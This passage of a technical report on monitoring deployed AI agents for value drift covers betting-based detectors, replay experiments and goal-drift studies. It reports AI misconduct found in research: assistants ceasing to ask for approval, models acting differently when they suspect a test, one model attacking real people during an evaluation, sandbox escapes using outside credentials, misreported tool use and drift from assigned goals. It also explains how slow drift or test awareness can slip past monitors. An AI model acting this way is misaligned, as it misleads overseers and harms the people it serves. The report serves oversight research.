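| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast under the anytime-valid guarantee, but under the weaker one it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. The ordinary martingale was about as fast as WATCH throughout, so the weights prevent false alarms while barely slowing detection. In earlier tests by Podkopaev and Ramdas, only a small fraction of ordinary martingales detected a shift that cut accuracy by more than 10%. But they studied changes in how common each label was, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict.

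### Putting the action in place of the label

Prinster and colleagues list AI agents as future work. To apply WATCH to the assistant, the company can use the context as the input and the action as the label. It also needs to choose a score, and the obvious choice can fail.

Take cases A and B from the discussion of simple detectors, where the mix of tasks changed in both but the policy changed only in case B. One possible score is how improbable the action was under the old policy. Another is the shortfall in asking: the old rate of asking on that kind of task, minus 1 if the assistant asked and 0 if it did not. With perfect weights and a large reference sample, the average p-values would be:

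| Score | Case A, unweighted | Case A, weighted | Case B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbability of the action | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Shortfall in asking | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If nothing had changed, the gambler would see an average of 0.50. The improbability score would cause a false alarm in case A without weights, and even with weights it almost misses case B. This is because the assistant rarely asked on routine tasks, so asking even less makes it look more typical there, which nearly cancels the effect of its odd behaviour on sensitive tasks. With the shortfall score and ε = −1, the gambler's wealth grows by about 6% per task in case B and passes 100 after about 77 tasks.

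The shortfall score works because the company guessed in advance how the assistant might change. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the gambler can revise that guess as records arrive. For each new record, the gambler picks a measure it expects to be higher now than before. The return on the bet is the measure's value for the new record minus its average over a fixed calibration set. In one version, a language model reads past records and proposes the measures. For the assistant, it might propose "leaves the risks out of its request for approval". The gambler must choose each measure before seeing the next record and without using the calibration set.

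In tests on three streams of text and images, including data from an AI system that writes clinical notes, these adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false alarm level. With calibration sets of 30 records, the average run length stayed close to its target, although the mathematical guarantee holds only in the limit of large sets. The method monitors for any change in the stream, so a company would still have to hold the context constant before treating an alarm as evidence about the assistant's policy.

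If a language model judges the outputs, the judge may change too. Li addresses this with a fixed set of examples that people have already graded. The current judge regrades some of them at regular intervals, and a second gambler bets that its grades have changed. Changes in the monitored product can't affect these examples, so an alarm from them points to the judge. When Li replaced one version of the judge with another, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When a stricter grading prompt made the product appear worse, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The judge must regrade the fixed examples often enough for their alarm to come before the main one or soon after it. Otherwise, the method will attribute the judge's change to the product.

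Li also found that a single test for the whole stream never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, at any of three sampling rates, while separate tests for each topic did. The company could run a separate detector for each kind of task. With five kinds, it would need to raise each threshold from 100 to 500 to keep the overall false alarm probability at 1%, which would lengthen the detection delay by about a third.

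### When one task affects the next

The theory behind WATCH's main test assumes that records are independent, apart from the one shift in inputs it allows for. The steps within an agent's job aren't independent. The test could count one skipped approval and the 12 similar payments that follow it as 13 separate surprises, and so pass the threshold. For similar reasons, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* recommends treating the whole interaction as the unit.

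The company should therefore give each job a single score, such as the total shortfall in asking over its steps, and use only the job's starting circumstances as context. Jobs can still affect one another through the assistant's saved notes, or through employees who learn to word their requests differently. Jobs from different users that share no memory come closest to what the theory requires.

The first four versions of the WATCH paper stated that its weighted p-values are independent under a wide range of conditions. Prinster and colleagues later found a gap in the proof, with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and gave a counterexample with only three observations. The corrected theorem requires "bag sufficiency", meaning that a new record may depend on which records came before it but not on their order. WATCH's test for covariate shift meets this condition automatically, so the correction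 doesn't affect the experiments. An agent's steps often violate the condition because their order matters, for example whether a payment came before or after its approval.

Other methods monitor the steps within a job. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one in which a verifier rates a language model's progress after every step, and the gambler's wealth is the ratio

M_t = p_fail(s₁, …, s_t) / p_success(s₁, …, s_t)

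Here s₁ to s_t are the ratings so far, and the two functions give the probability of that sequence in failed runs and in successful runs. Because the ratio uses whole sequences, the steps need not be independent. The method shows that a particular job is probably going wrong, but a job can go wrong without any change in the agent.

Feedback also undermines the paired diagnosis. If the assistant stops asking for approval and its mistakes bring in complaints, the inputs-only detector will react to the complaints and the main detector to the missing requests. WATCH would then report an extreme covariate shift, even though the policy changed first and caused the complaints. The order of the alarms is weak evidence of which change came first, because one detector can easily take 100 records longer than another to respond.

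In the same situation, the reference set can also become contaminated, because WATCH keeps adding new records to it until the inputs-only detector passes its threshold, including any that the changed assistant produced. The company can reduce both problems by freezing the reference set from the start and testing tasks with a precedent separately from those without one. When both detectors raise an alarm, the company should treat the cause as unknown.

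### How an adaptive baseline absorbs slow drift

A monitor that keeps updating its reference period can miss a large change that happens slowly. Suppose the assistant asks for approval on 60% of sensitive tasks and the rate falls by one point a week, reaching 35% after 25 weeks. The company handles 200 such tasks a week and compares each week with the previous four. The expected difference is at most 2.5 points, or about 0.6 standard errors, so the monitor will probably never flag the decline. Comparing the last week with the four weeks before the decline began would show a fall of about 25 points, or more than 6 standard errors.

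Ordinary conformal martingales have this weakness because they add each new record to the reference set. Shaer, Bar and colleagues call it "test-time contamination" in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (2026). In their simulations, p-values moved sharply after a sudden change and then drifted back toward 0.5 as the changed records filled the reference set.

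Freezing the reference set creates another difficulty. If the sample happens to be slightly unrepresentative, every later p-value will be off in the same direction, and the gambler can profit from the error even though nothing has changed. Shaer and colleagues therefore make the gambler pay for the uncertainty:

h(p) = 1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η| e, with e = √[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

Here η is the size of the bet, n is the number of reference records, and δ is the accepted risk that the sample is worse than e allows for. For δ = 10%, e is 0.12 with 100 records, 0.055 with 500 and 0.039 with 1,000. The gambler can expect to win only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than e. In case B the difference was 0.10, so 100 reference tasks would be too few however long the company waited. In the experiments, the method beat the ordinary martingale once it had about 500 reference records, and it also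 detected gradual shifts faster. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in importance weights, so a company would need to add a further margin for them. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead calculates exactly how the ranks of new records against a fixed sample should behave when nothing has changed.

Comparing an assistant with a fixed reference can cause false alarms, because its behaviour should change when its instructions do. In simulations, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found that monitors with fixed baselines flagged agents' legitimate learning, while monitors with adaptive baselines missed an agent that became harmful slowly enough.

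The company can handle this by replacing the reference only when somebody has approved a specific change, and only for the tasks the change affects. A higher limit on refunds, for example, is no reason to accept new behaviour on contract changes. The company should also keep the original reference, so that a series of small approvals doesn't add up to a large change that nobody approved.

### How long detection takes

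The delay before an alarm depends on how large the change is and how rare false alarms must be. The classical result concerns CUSUM, a procedure that E. S. Page introduced in 1954, which adds up evidence for a change and starts again whenever the total falls below zero. As *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) sets out, a CUSUM detector that knows the old and new behaviour can have an average run length of at least L with a delay of roughly

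delay ≈ ln(L) / I, where I = Σ_a π₁(a) ln[π₁(a) / π₀(a)]

The quantity I is the average evidence per task. The table applies the formula to drops in how often the agent asks on sensitive tasks, and gives the delay as a number of tasks.

| Fall in rate of asking | L = 1,000 | L = 20,000 | L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 60% to 35% | 54 | 78 | 109 |
| From 60% to 50% | 338 | 485 | 677 |
| From 60% to 55% | 1,342 | 1,924 | 2,685 |

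Making false alarms 1,000 times rarer only doubles the delay, while halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the delay. A company can therefore set a strict false alarm limit, but it has to decide how small a change is worth detecting. Real delays will usually be longer than these figures, because the new rate isn't known in advance. When comparing products, the company should set each to the same average run length before measuring delays, as *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) does with detectors of false statements by language models.

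Under the anytime-valid guarantee, the detection delay also depends on how long the assistant has behaved normally. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) tested Shaer and colleagues' detector in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*. Its median delay was 24 observations when the change came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations, because the gambler had lost money in the meantime and had to win it back.

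Liu and colleagues divide the initial stake among many gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different time. Those who start just after the change still have their whole share. The anytime-valid guarantee holds because the gamblers share one unit of money, and it would fail if each brought a fresh unit. On photographs that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, this method cut the median detection delay from 245 images to 51. The delay still grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, and Liu and colleagues proved that no detector with an anytime-valid guarantee can avoid this.

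The weaker guarantee is reasonable if an alarm only prompts someone to read a sample of the log. If an alarm automatically suspends the assistant, the company may prefer the anytime-valid guarantee. The company can also set a fixed end date, such as the end of the quarter, and use a lower threshold calibrated for that period, as *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) proposes.

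None of these choices helps much with rare tasks. If the assistant makes ten very large payments a week, even a fall from 60% to 35% would take about eight weeks to detect at an average run length of 20,000 payments. By then the assistant would have made nearly 80 of these very large payments under its new policy. To detect the change sooner, the company would have to give the assistant test tasks instead of waiting for real ones. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) used a betting method to detect changes in toxicity and translation quality with a few hundred test prompts.

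## Running the old and the current agent on the same tasks

The methods so far work from the log, so they can only estimate how the old assistant would have handled the current tasks. If the company still has the old version, it can run that version on those tasks and see how it handles them.

### Two versions and two sets of tasks

In case B, the assistant asked for approval on 20% of tasks both before and after the mix of work changed. Suppose the company now draws a sample of tasks from each period and gives both samples to both versions:

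| | Old tasks | New tasks | Effect of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| Current assistant | 11% | 20% | +9 points |
| Effect of the assistant | −9 points | −15 points | |

The assistant is the same across each row, so any difference within a row comes from the tasks, while differences within a column come from the assistant because the tasks are the same. The log contains only the two figures of 20%, and we can't measure either effect from them.

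Importance weighting also gives 35% for the old assistant on new tasks, but only if the company has logged every circumstance that matters. In the experiment, both versions receive the same request with all its details, so an unlogged detail can't distort the comparison.

The company has to decide what counts as part of the old assistant. Instructions and tools are context, so both versions should get the same ones. The model, its settings and the software around it belong to the version. Saved notes could count as either, and the company can swap them separately. Changing one component at a time shows which one caused a difference. Clearing an agent's history is a different test, which the next section covers.

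### Tasks without a precedent

The experiment helps most with unfamiliar tasks, where adjustment fails. In the earlier example, 12% of tasks had no precedent and the current assistant asked on half of them, so the policy's effect on the overall rate could lie anywhere between −10.4 and +1.6 points. If the old assistant asks on 80% of those tasks when run on them, the effect is 0.88 × (−5) + 0.12 × (−30) = −8.0 points.

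Nobody approved how the old assistant handles requests from a new subsidiary, because it never received any. If both versions pay the subsidiary's suppliers without asking for approval, the assistant's behavior hasn't changed, but it may still be wrong. The managers who own the spending rules need to review a sample of these tasks and judge whether the assistant handled them correctly. The two versions will also agree if both have had the same unwanted goal from the start.

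### Choosing the tasks and freezing the surroundings

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on both a lasting set of tasks and a fresh one. The lasting set lets the company compare this month's result with last year's, and the fresh set reflects the current work. For the assistant, both sets could be random samples of jobs, with large payments added because a random sample would contain few.

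The replayed assistant must not pay anyone, so the company needs a copy of the customer records as they stood when each job began and a payment tool that only simulates payments. Both versions should run during the same days, so that any change in the shared software affects both.

OpenAI has tried something similar on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut the conversations off at a user's message and had a newer model write the next response, which corresponds to running the current assistant on old tasks. When the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay had predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases.

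The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because the model and the tasks now matched the deployment, any remaining error had to come from the replay itself. Most of the largest errors came from this source. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

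The company should therefore replay all four combinations, including the two already in its log. Suppose the current assistant asks on 20% of new tasks in the log but on 30% of the same tasks in the replay. Comparing the old assistant's replayed rate with the current assistant's logged rate would then mistake the effect of a faulty replay for a change in the assistant. Comparing the two assistants' replayed rates avoids this error if the fault affects both versions equally.

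### How much an unchanged agent varies

Before comparing versions, the company has to know how much one version's behavior varies when it repeats the same task. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six older models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

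Yagubyan scored the similarity between runs from 0 to 1. The order of an agent's tool calls averaged 0.87, and the arguments in those calls, such as search terms and dates, averaged 0.69. The final wording matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons. A company should therefore compare what the agent did rather than its exact wording, which would almost always differ.

Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign because it did not predict failure. This is plausible for search terms, but a payment's amount and destination account are also arguments. The company should require close agreement on those.

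Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose its most probable output, doesn't remove the variation between runs. *MemCode* (2026), a study of agent memory, ran a 1,540-question test six times at temperature zero on a hosted model, and the highest and lowest accuracy still differed by 0.84 percentage points.

Ignoring this variation can make a comparison meaningless. *RADE* measures drift as the probability that two versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

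D = P[g₀(x) ≠ g₁(x)]

Here x is a request, and g₀(x) and g₁(x) are the outcomes the old and current versions choose, such as "answer" or "escalate". *RADE* treats a nonzero D only as a reason to inspect the requests concerned. But suppose the assistant's decisions are as random as its rates suggest, so that the old version has a 60% chance of asking on any given sensitive task. On the new tasks in case B, the old and current versions would then disagree 33.5% of the time, compared with 33% for two runs of the old version.

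The direction of the disagreements is far more informative. Out of 1,000 new tasks, only the old assistant would ask on about 242, and only the current one on about 92. Two runs of an unchanged assistant would give about 165 each way. Dividing the difference of 150 by the square root of the number of disagreements, 334, gives a z-score of about 8. (Statisticians call this McNemar's test.)

Repeated runs show how much the assistant varies on the same task, but after that, new tasks usually improve the estimate more than further repeats. In this example, the standard error of the estimated fall is 2.5 points if each version runs 500 tasks once, and 2.7 points if each runs 100 tasks five times. The gap would be wider if the change differed more from task to task. Repeats are most useful for rare work, such as very large payments, where the company has few tasks.

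### Setting a tolerance

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, used run-to-run variation as the minimum threshold for detecting change. They gave three open-weight models the same role description, memories and rules. Each model went through each of 96 scenarios from 12 regulated fields five times, choosing an action and defending it when challenged. They first reloaded each model in a fresh session, then compared it with the other two. A separate model judged whether the final choice complied with the rules.

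| Comparison | Change in compliance (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM, reloaded | −0.5 | −3.4 to +2.3 |
| Gemma, reloaded | −0.8 | −2.5 to +0.8 |
| DeepSeek, reloaded | +0.2 | −2.9 to +3.1 |
| GLM to DeepSeek | +0.7 | −1.8 to +3.5 |
| DeepSeek to Gemma | +2.5 | +0.1 to +5.3 |
| GLM to Gemma | +3.3 | +0.7 to +6.2 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that replacing GLM with DeepSeek preserved the agent's behaviour and that both switches involving Gemma changed it. The evidence for a change is weaker for DeepSeek and Gemma, because the interval barely excludes zero and the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons. The finding that behaviour was preserved is also uncertain, because a change as large as 3.5 points could still be indistinguishable from noise. With fewer tests, even larger changes could go undetected, so a company that tested less would more easily conclude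 that its agent's behaviour was preserved.

It is safer to set a tolerance in advance and declare the assistant unchanged only if the whole interval falls within it. With a tolerance of 5 points either way, only the switch from GLM to DeepSeek passes. With a tolerance of 3 points, none of the three passes, and the company needs more runs. The tolerance should depend on the task. Five points may be acceptable for small refunds, but probably not for payments to new suppliers.

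Before each scenario, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, including runs in which it later broke them, so the answers did not help predict violations. Adding an instruction that the agent's values remained unchanged after an update made no significant difference.

The shared role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no significant effect on the other two models. Notes that help keep one model within its authority may therefore have no effect on its successor. Kang and colleagues used a single multiple-choice benchmark and a fixed set of memories, so their figures are weak evidence of how large the change would be for an agent with months of its own notes.

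### Checking that the old version is still the old version

A company that uses a hosted model can't keep a copy of it and can only request it by the provider's name for it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that the model behind that name can change. The company should therefore check before each comparison that the reference model is still the one it approved.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares a service's current completions with those from a reference, which can be the same service at an earlier date. The user collects completions of the same prompts from both. The test then applies the maximum mean discrepancy, comparing completions only when they answer the same prompt. It treats two completions as similar if they have the same tokens (words or parts of words) in the same positions.

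In simulations with 25 prompts and ten completions of each, the test detected compressed and watermarked versions of a model with a median power of 77.4%. It also detected further training on computer code, even though the prompts asked the model to continue passages from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

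*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheaper test, which requests a single token and the probabilities the model gave to the candidate tokens. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The cheaper test was also better at telling altered models from unaltered ones, with an area under the curve of 0.915 against 0.670. The researchers tracked 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. The method works only if the provider reveals the probabilities.

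An alarm from one of these tests is not evidence of value drift, because a change in the serving software can alter a model's outputs while its weights stay the same, as *API-TAIL* (2026) notes in its review of the field. After an alarm, the company should rerun the reference version on the lasting set of tasks. If its rate of asking hasn't changed, the old version can still serve as a reference for that behaviour.

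Once a provider retires a model, a company that relied on it can no longer run the old agent to compare it with the current one. The company can prepare by running the old agent many times on a large collection of tasks and storing the results. These results record how the old agent handled those tasks, but not how it would have handled tasks that arrive later. A company that runs an open-weight model can avoid this problem by keeping the weights.

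### When a replay departs from the original

An agent's surroundings respond to what it does. If the current assistant asks an employee a question that the old one never asked, the log contains no answer. Williams and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by generating only the next response. That works for a chat, but an agent's job may involve hundreds of tool calls. The company also can't run an untested version on live systems, because that might cause the harm it is trying to predict.

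For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. A separate model then compared the real and simulated sessions, and picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6%.

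This is encouraging, although the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against that judge. The original session also helps the simulator less when the new model takes a very different path, so the replay may be least realistic on the jobs where the agent has changed most. The company could compare versions of the assistant only up to the point where they first diverge, and have a person review what follows.

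Cost also limits how many jobs a company can run. Running two versions five times on 1,000 tasks from each of two periods takes 20,000 jobs. The company could run a small sample every week and the full comparison only after an alarm from the log.

A fixed set of tasks also becomes less representative as the work changes. Williams and colleagues' predictions were off by an average factor of 1.75 when they used recent conversations and 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Behaviour varied even within one release, so they suggested using the most recent traffic.

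### When the agent suspects a test

All these comparisons assume that the agent treats a replayed task like a real one, but recent models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than earlier Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

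Suspicion can distort the comparison even if the tasks are identical. Let s be the share of replays in which the agent suspects a test, and let r_S and r_N be its rates of asking when it does and doesn't. The replay then measures

r = s r_S + (1 − s) r_N

whereas the company wants to know r_N, assuming the agent rarely suspects a test in real work. Suppose the two versions behave as follows on sensitive tasks:

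| | Old assistant | Current assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Asks when it suspects no test | 60% | 35% |
| Asks when it suspects a test | 90% | 90% |
| Share of replays with suspicion | 10% | 50% |
| Rate of asking in the replay | 63% | 62.5% |

The replay shows almost no change, although the assistant now asks far less often in real work. If only how often the assistant suspected a test had changed, the replay would show a rise from 63% to 75%. The replay can also understate a change when both versions suspect a test equally often. If both did so in 90% of replays and always behaved alike when they did, the 25-point fall would appear as a fall of 2.5 points.

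An agent that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act on the thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an Anthropic measure that comes closer to showing whether a model does, using its internal activity as well as its text. A judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed those choices, so nobody can correct for it.

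This makes some apparent improvements hard to interpret. Help Net Security reports that in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 21% of the time and Mythos 5.2 did so 3.1% of the time. The drop could reflect better behavior, more frequent suspicion or both.

The company also cannot assume that agents always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about how they were being overseen, and that respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for ranking models even where the rates they measured were wrong.

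Bad conduct in a test deserves more weight than good conduct. During a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in reconstructions of the test, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

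An agent should be less likely to mistake replayed real work for a test than an invented scenario. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own sessions, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations. Newer models may be more likely to detect replays, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that a replay is artificial.

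The company can check for this by comparing the current assistant's replayed behaviour with its logged behaviour on the same tasks. If the assistant asks on 35% of sensitive tasks in the log but 62.5% in the replay, suspicion or some other fault is changing its behaviour, and the comparison with the old version is unreliable. The company can run the same check for the old assistant on old tasks, but not on new tasks, because the old assistant has no log for them.

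## When history, memory and pressure change what an agent pursues

Comparing two versions of an agent shows what a new model changed, but an agent can also change while its model stays the same. Suppose the assistant asks for approval on 60% of sensitive tasks in its first week and on 35% after three months of conversations and saved notes, with no change to the model's weights. Whether this counts as value drift depends on whether the agent includes its history and notes or only the model.

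### Model, notes and conversation

Let x be a task and h_t the history available to the assistant at time t. With fixed weights, the model's policy π(a|x, h) is a fixed function. The policy that employees actually meet is

ρ_t(a|x) = π(a|x, h_t)

and it can change whenever the history does. If the agent is the model alone, history is one more input, and the assistant is an unchanged agent in a new context. If the agent includes its history, ρ_t is its policy, and the fall from 60% to 35% is a policy change and possibly value drift.

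Both readings are reasonable. The same model may serve many other companies whose assistants haven't changed, so it would be odd to conclude that the model has new values. But the company relies on the assistant as a whole, and if the assistant's notes push it in the same direction across hundreds of tasks, they affect its behavior as an objective would.

Researchers differ on what counts as part of an agent. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a personalised agent as a model, its tools and the state it saves between sessions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes the lasting software around the model but excludes state that disappears after a task. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users interact with a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation. The philosopher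 Jonathan Birch rejects that view, according to *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*.

| What counts as the agent | Change caused by saved notes | Change caused by the current conversation | What the monitor holds constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New context | New context | Task, notes and conversation |
| The model, its tools and its notes | Policy change | New context | Task and conversation |
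| All of these and the conversation | Policy change | Policy change | Task |

A monitor that uses the narrowest boundary, counting only the weights and software as the assistant, can't detect any change while those stay fixed, however badly the assistant behaves. The widest boundary may cause an alert when the assistant has only learned that a customer moved. The company can avoid both problems by counting as context only the history that should affect an action, such as an earlier approval in the same job. A habit of skipping approval, picked up because staff always clicked "yes", shouldn't affect an action, so the company should treat its effects as a change in the assistant. The narrow boundary is still useful for repairs, because if the model hasn't changed, the company can correct the notes and keep the model.

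A policy change of this kind need not involve a new objective, because the assistant may only have lost a rule. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, let them work, and then asked for something the rule prohibited. No model broke the rule while the full history was visible, but after software compressed the history into a summary, the models broke it 30% of the time. Violations stayed at 0% when the rule survived in the summary, and reinserting the rule after each compression brought them back to 0%. Compression raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms. The company should therefore check that its spending rules are still in the assistant's context before it suspects a new objective.

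### The stock-trading experiments

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents keep to an assigned goal when their surroundings favour another. The agent manages a simulated investment fund. Its instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, while news and messages from stakeholders favour profit. Each simulated quarter, the agent buys and sells stocks, and each stock suits only one of the two goals.

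Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal. The score for drift through actions compares a run under pressure (e) with a baseline run (b):

GD = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

If the agent invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Without the baseline, a poor trader could look like a drifting one. However, Arike and colleagues set negative differences to zero in each of the 20 pairs of runs before averaging, so random variation alone gives a score above zero. If the difference varied randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, an agent that had not drifted would score about 0.04 on average.

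The scores were often much larger. Under pressure and with the goal stated plainly, the four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

In another test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell the old ones. Overall, the models failed to undo earlier choices more often than they made new bad ones. A monitor that checks only new actions would miss these failures. For example, the assistant might stop making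 unapproved payments but leave an unapproved standing order in place.

To find out why the agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most drift scores fell sharply, so the length of the history was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier responses with random strings, drift rose with the number of such responses. This suggests that agents partly copy the pattern of their past behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

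### Inheriting another agent's drift

Newer models resist the same pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment between December 2025 and February 2026 with GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested the last two both with and without "thinking", in which the model reasons before it answers. Their score describes the fund's holdings at step t:

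GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_assigned − B_other) / B_total

Here B_assigned and B_other are the amounts invested in line with each goal, and B_total is the whole budget. A fund that fully follows the assigned goal scores 0, an even split scores 0.5, and a fund that fully follows the other goal scores 1. Unlike the earlier score, this one can return to zero if the agent corrects itself.

| Test | History before the measured steps | Result |
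|---|---|---|
| Pressure alone | None | Near-zero drift over 30 steps, except in GPT-4o mini |
| Taking over a drifted record | 30 steps by GPT-4o mini | Qwen3 and Gemini without thinking adopted the drift; only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the goal |
| Switching goals | 32 steps on a temporary goal | Most newer models drifted little; Qwen3 and both Claude versions drifted more |
| Taking over after a missed switch | 32 steps on the temporary goal and 10 more, all by GPT-4o mini | Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero within 10 steps |
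| Reversed goal | 15 of the model's own steps on the opposite goal | Qwen3 and Claude without thinking consistently kept the old goal |

A near-zero drift score in a fresh run is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it takes over another agent's history. This matters when a company upgrades its assistant's model but keeps the old notes. The evidence that models inherit drift under pressure is narrow, though, because every model took over the same drifted run.

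Some of the apparent drift also came from an ambiguous prompt. Several models stated the right goal and invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, possibly because the original experiment's prompt didn't make clear that they should sell them. When Menon and colleagues added a sentence clarifying that the budget included existing investments, GPT-5 mini, which had struggled with the original prompt, followed the goal consistently. The extra sentence made little difference for most other models, so ambiguity explains only part of the result.

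A tendency to obey the system prompt over the user doesn't explain inherited drift well either. When the two gave contradictory goals, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3 followed it the next most often, yet it was among the models that most readily inherited drift.

The results were very different in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths put pressure on it to treat the sickest first. Menon and colleagues measured drift as the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. After taking over a record made under pressure, only Qwen3 showed notable lasting drift. They suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund, but the models may also have had views about the two goals. Many people would prefer an agent that drifted towards treating the sickest first,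 so a company that finds goal drift still has to judge whether it is harmful.

### Drift towards values the model already holds

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson et al., 2026) tested whether the direction of drift depends on the model's own values. A coding agent running GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok Code Fast 1 received an instruction that favoured one value over another, then carried out 12 tasks in random order. The researchers tried both directions for three pairs of values, with and without code comments that argued for the other value, and ran each combination ten times.

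When the instruction favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini's violation rate reached 100% by the ninth task, though with only ten runs the true rate could still be as low as about 70%. When the instruction favoured security, it showed no comparable drift towards efficiency. Under pressure towards privacy, GPT-5 mini went from never violating its instruction to almost always violating it, and Haiku 4.5 also shifted strongly. Both models almost always followed instructions that protected privacy. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, gave up privacy for more useful data under pressure.

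This asymmetry fits poorly with the agents having acquired new objectives during the run. A better explanation is that training had already given them a preference for security or privacy, and the instruction lost influence as arguments against it accumulated. The agents' policy changed during the run, but a test of the model's values could have predicted the direction. The company could therefore test its assistant in advance on rules that conflict with values the model is likely to hold, such as a rule against telling customers about certain fees.

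Even without pressure, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke an instruction that favoured convenience over security. A language model used to detect deliberate violations found none in these cases, which suggests that the agents had failed to follow the instruction rather than acted on their values. The codebases were small and the instructions somewhat artificial.

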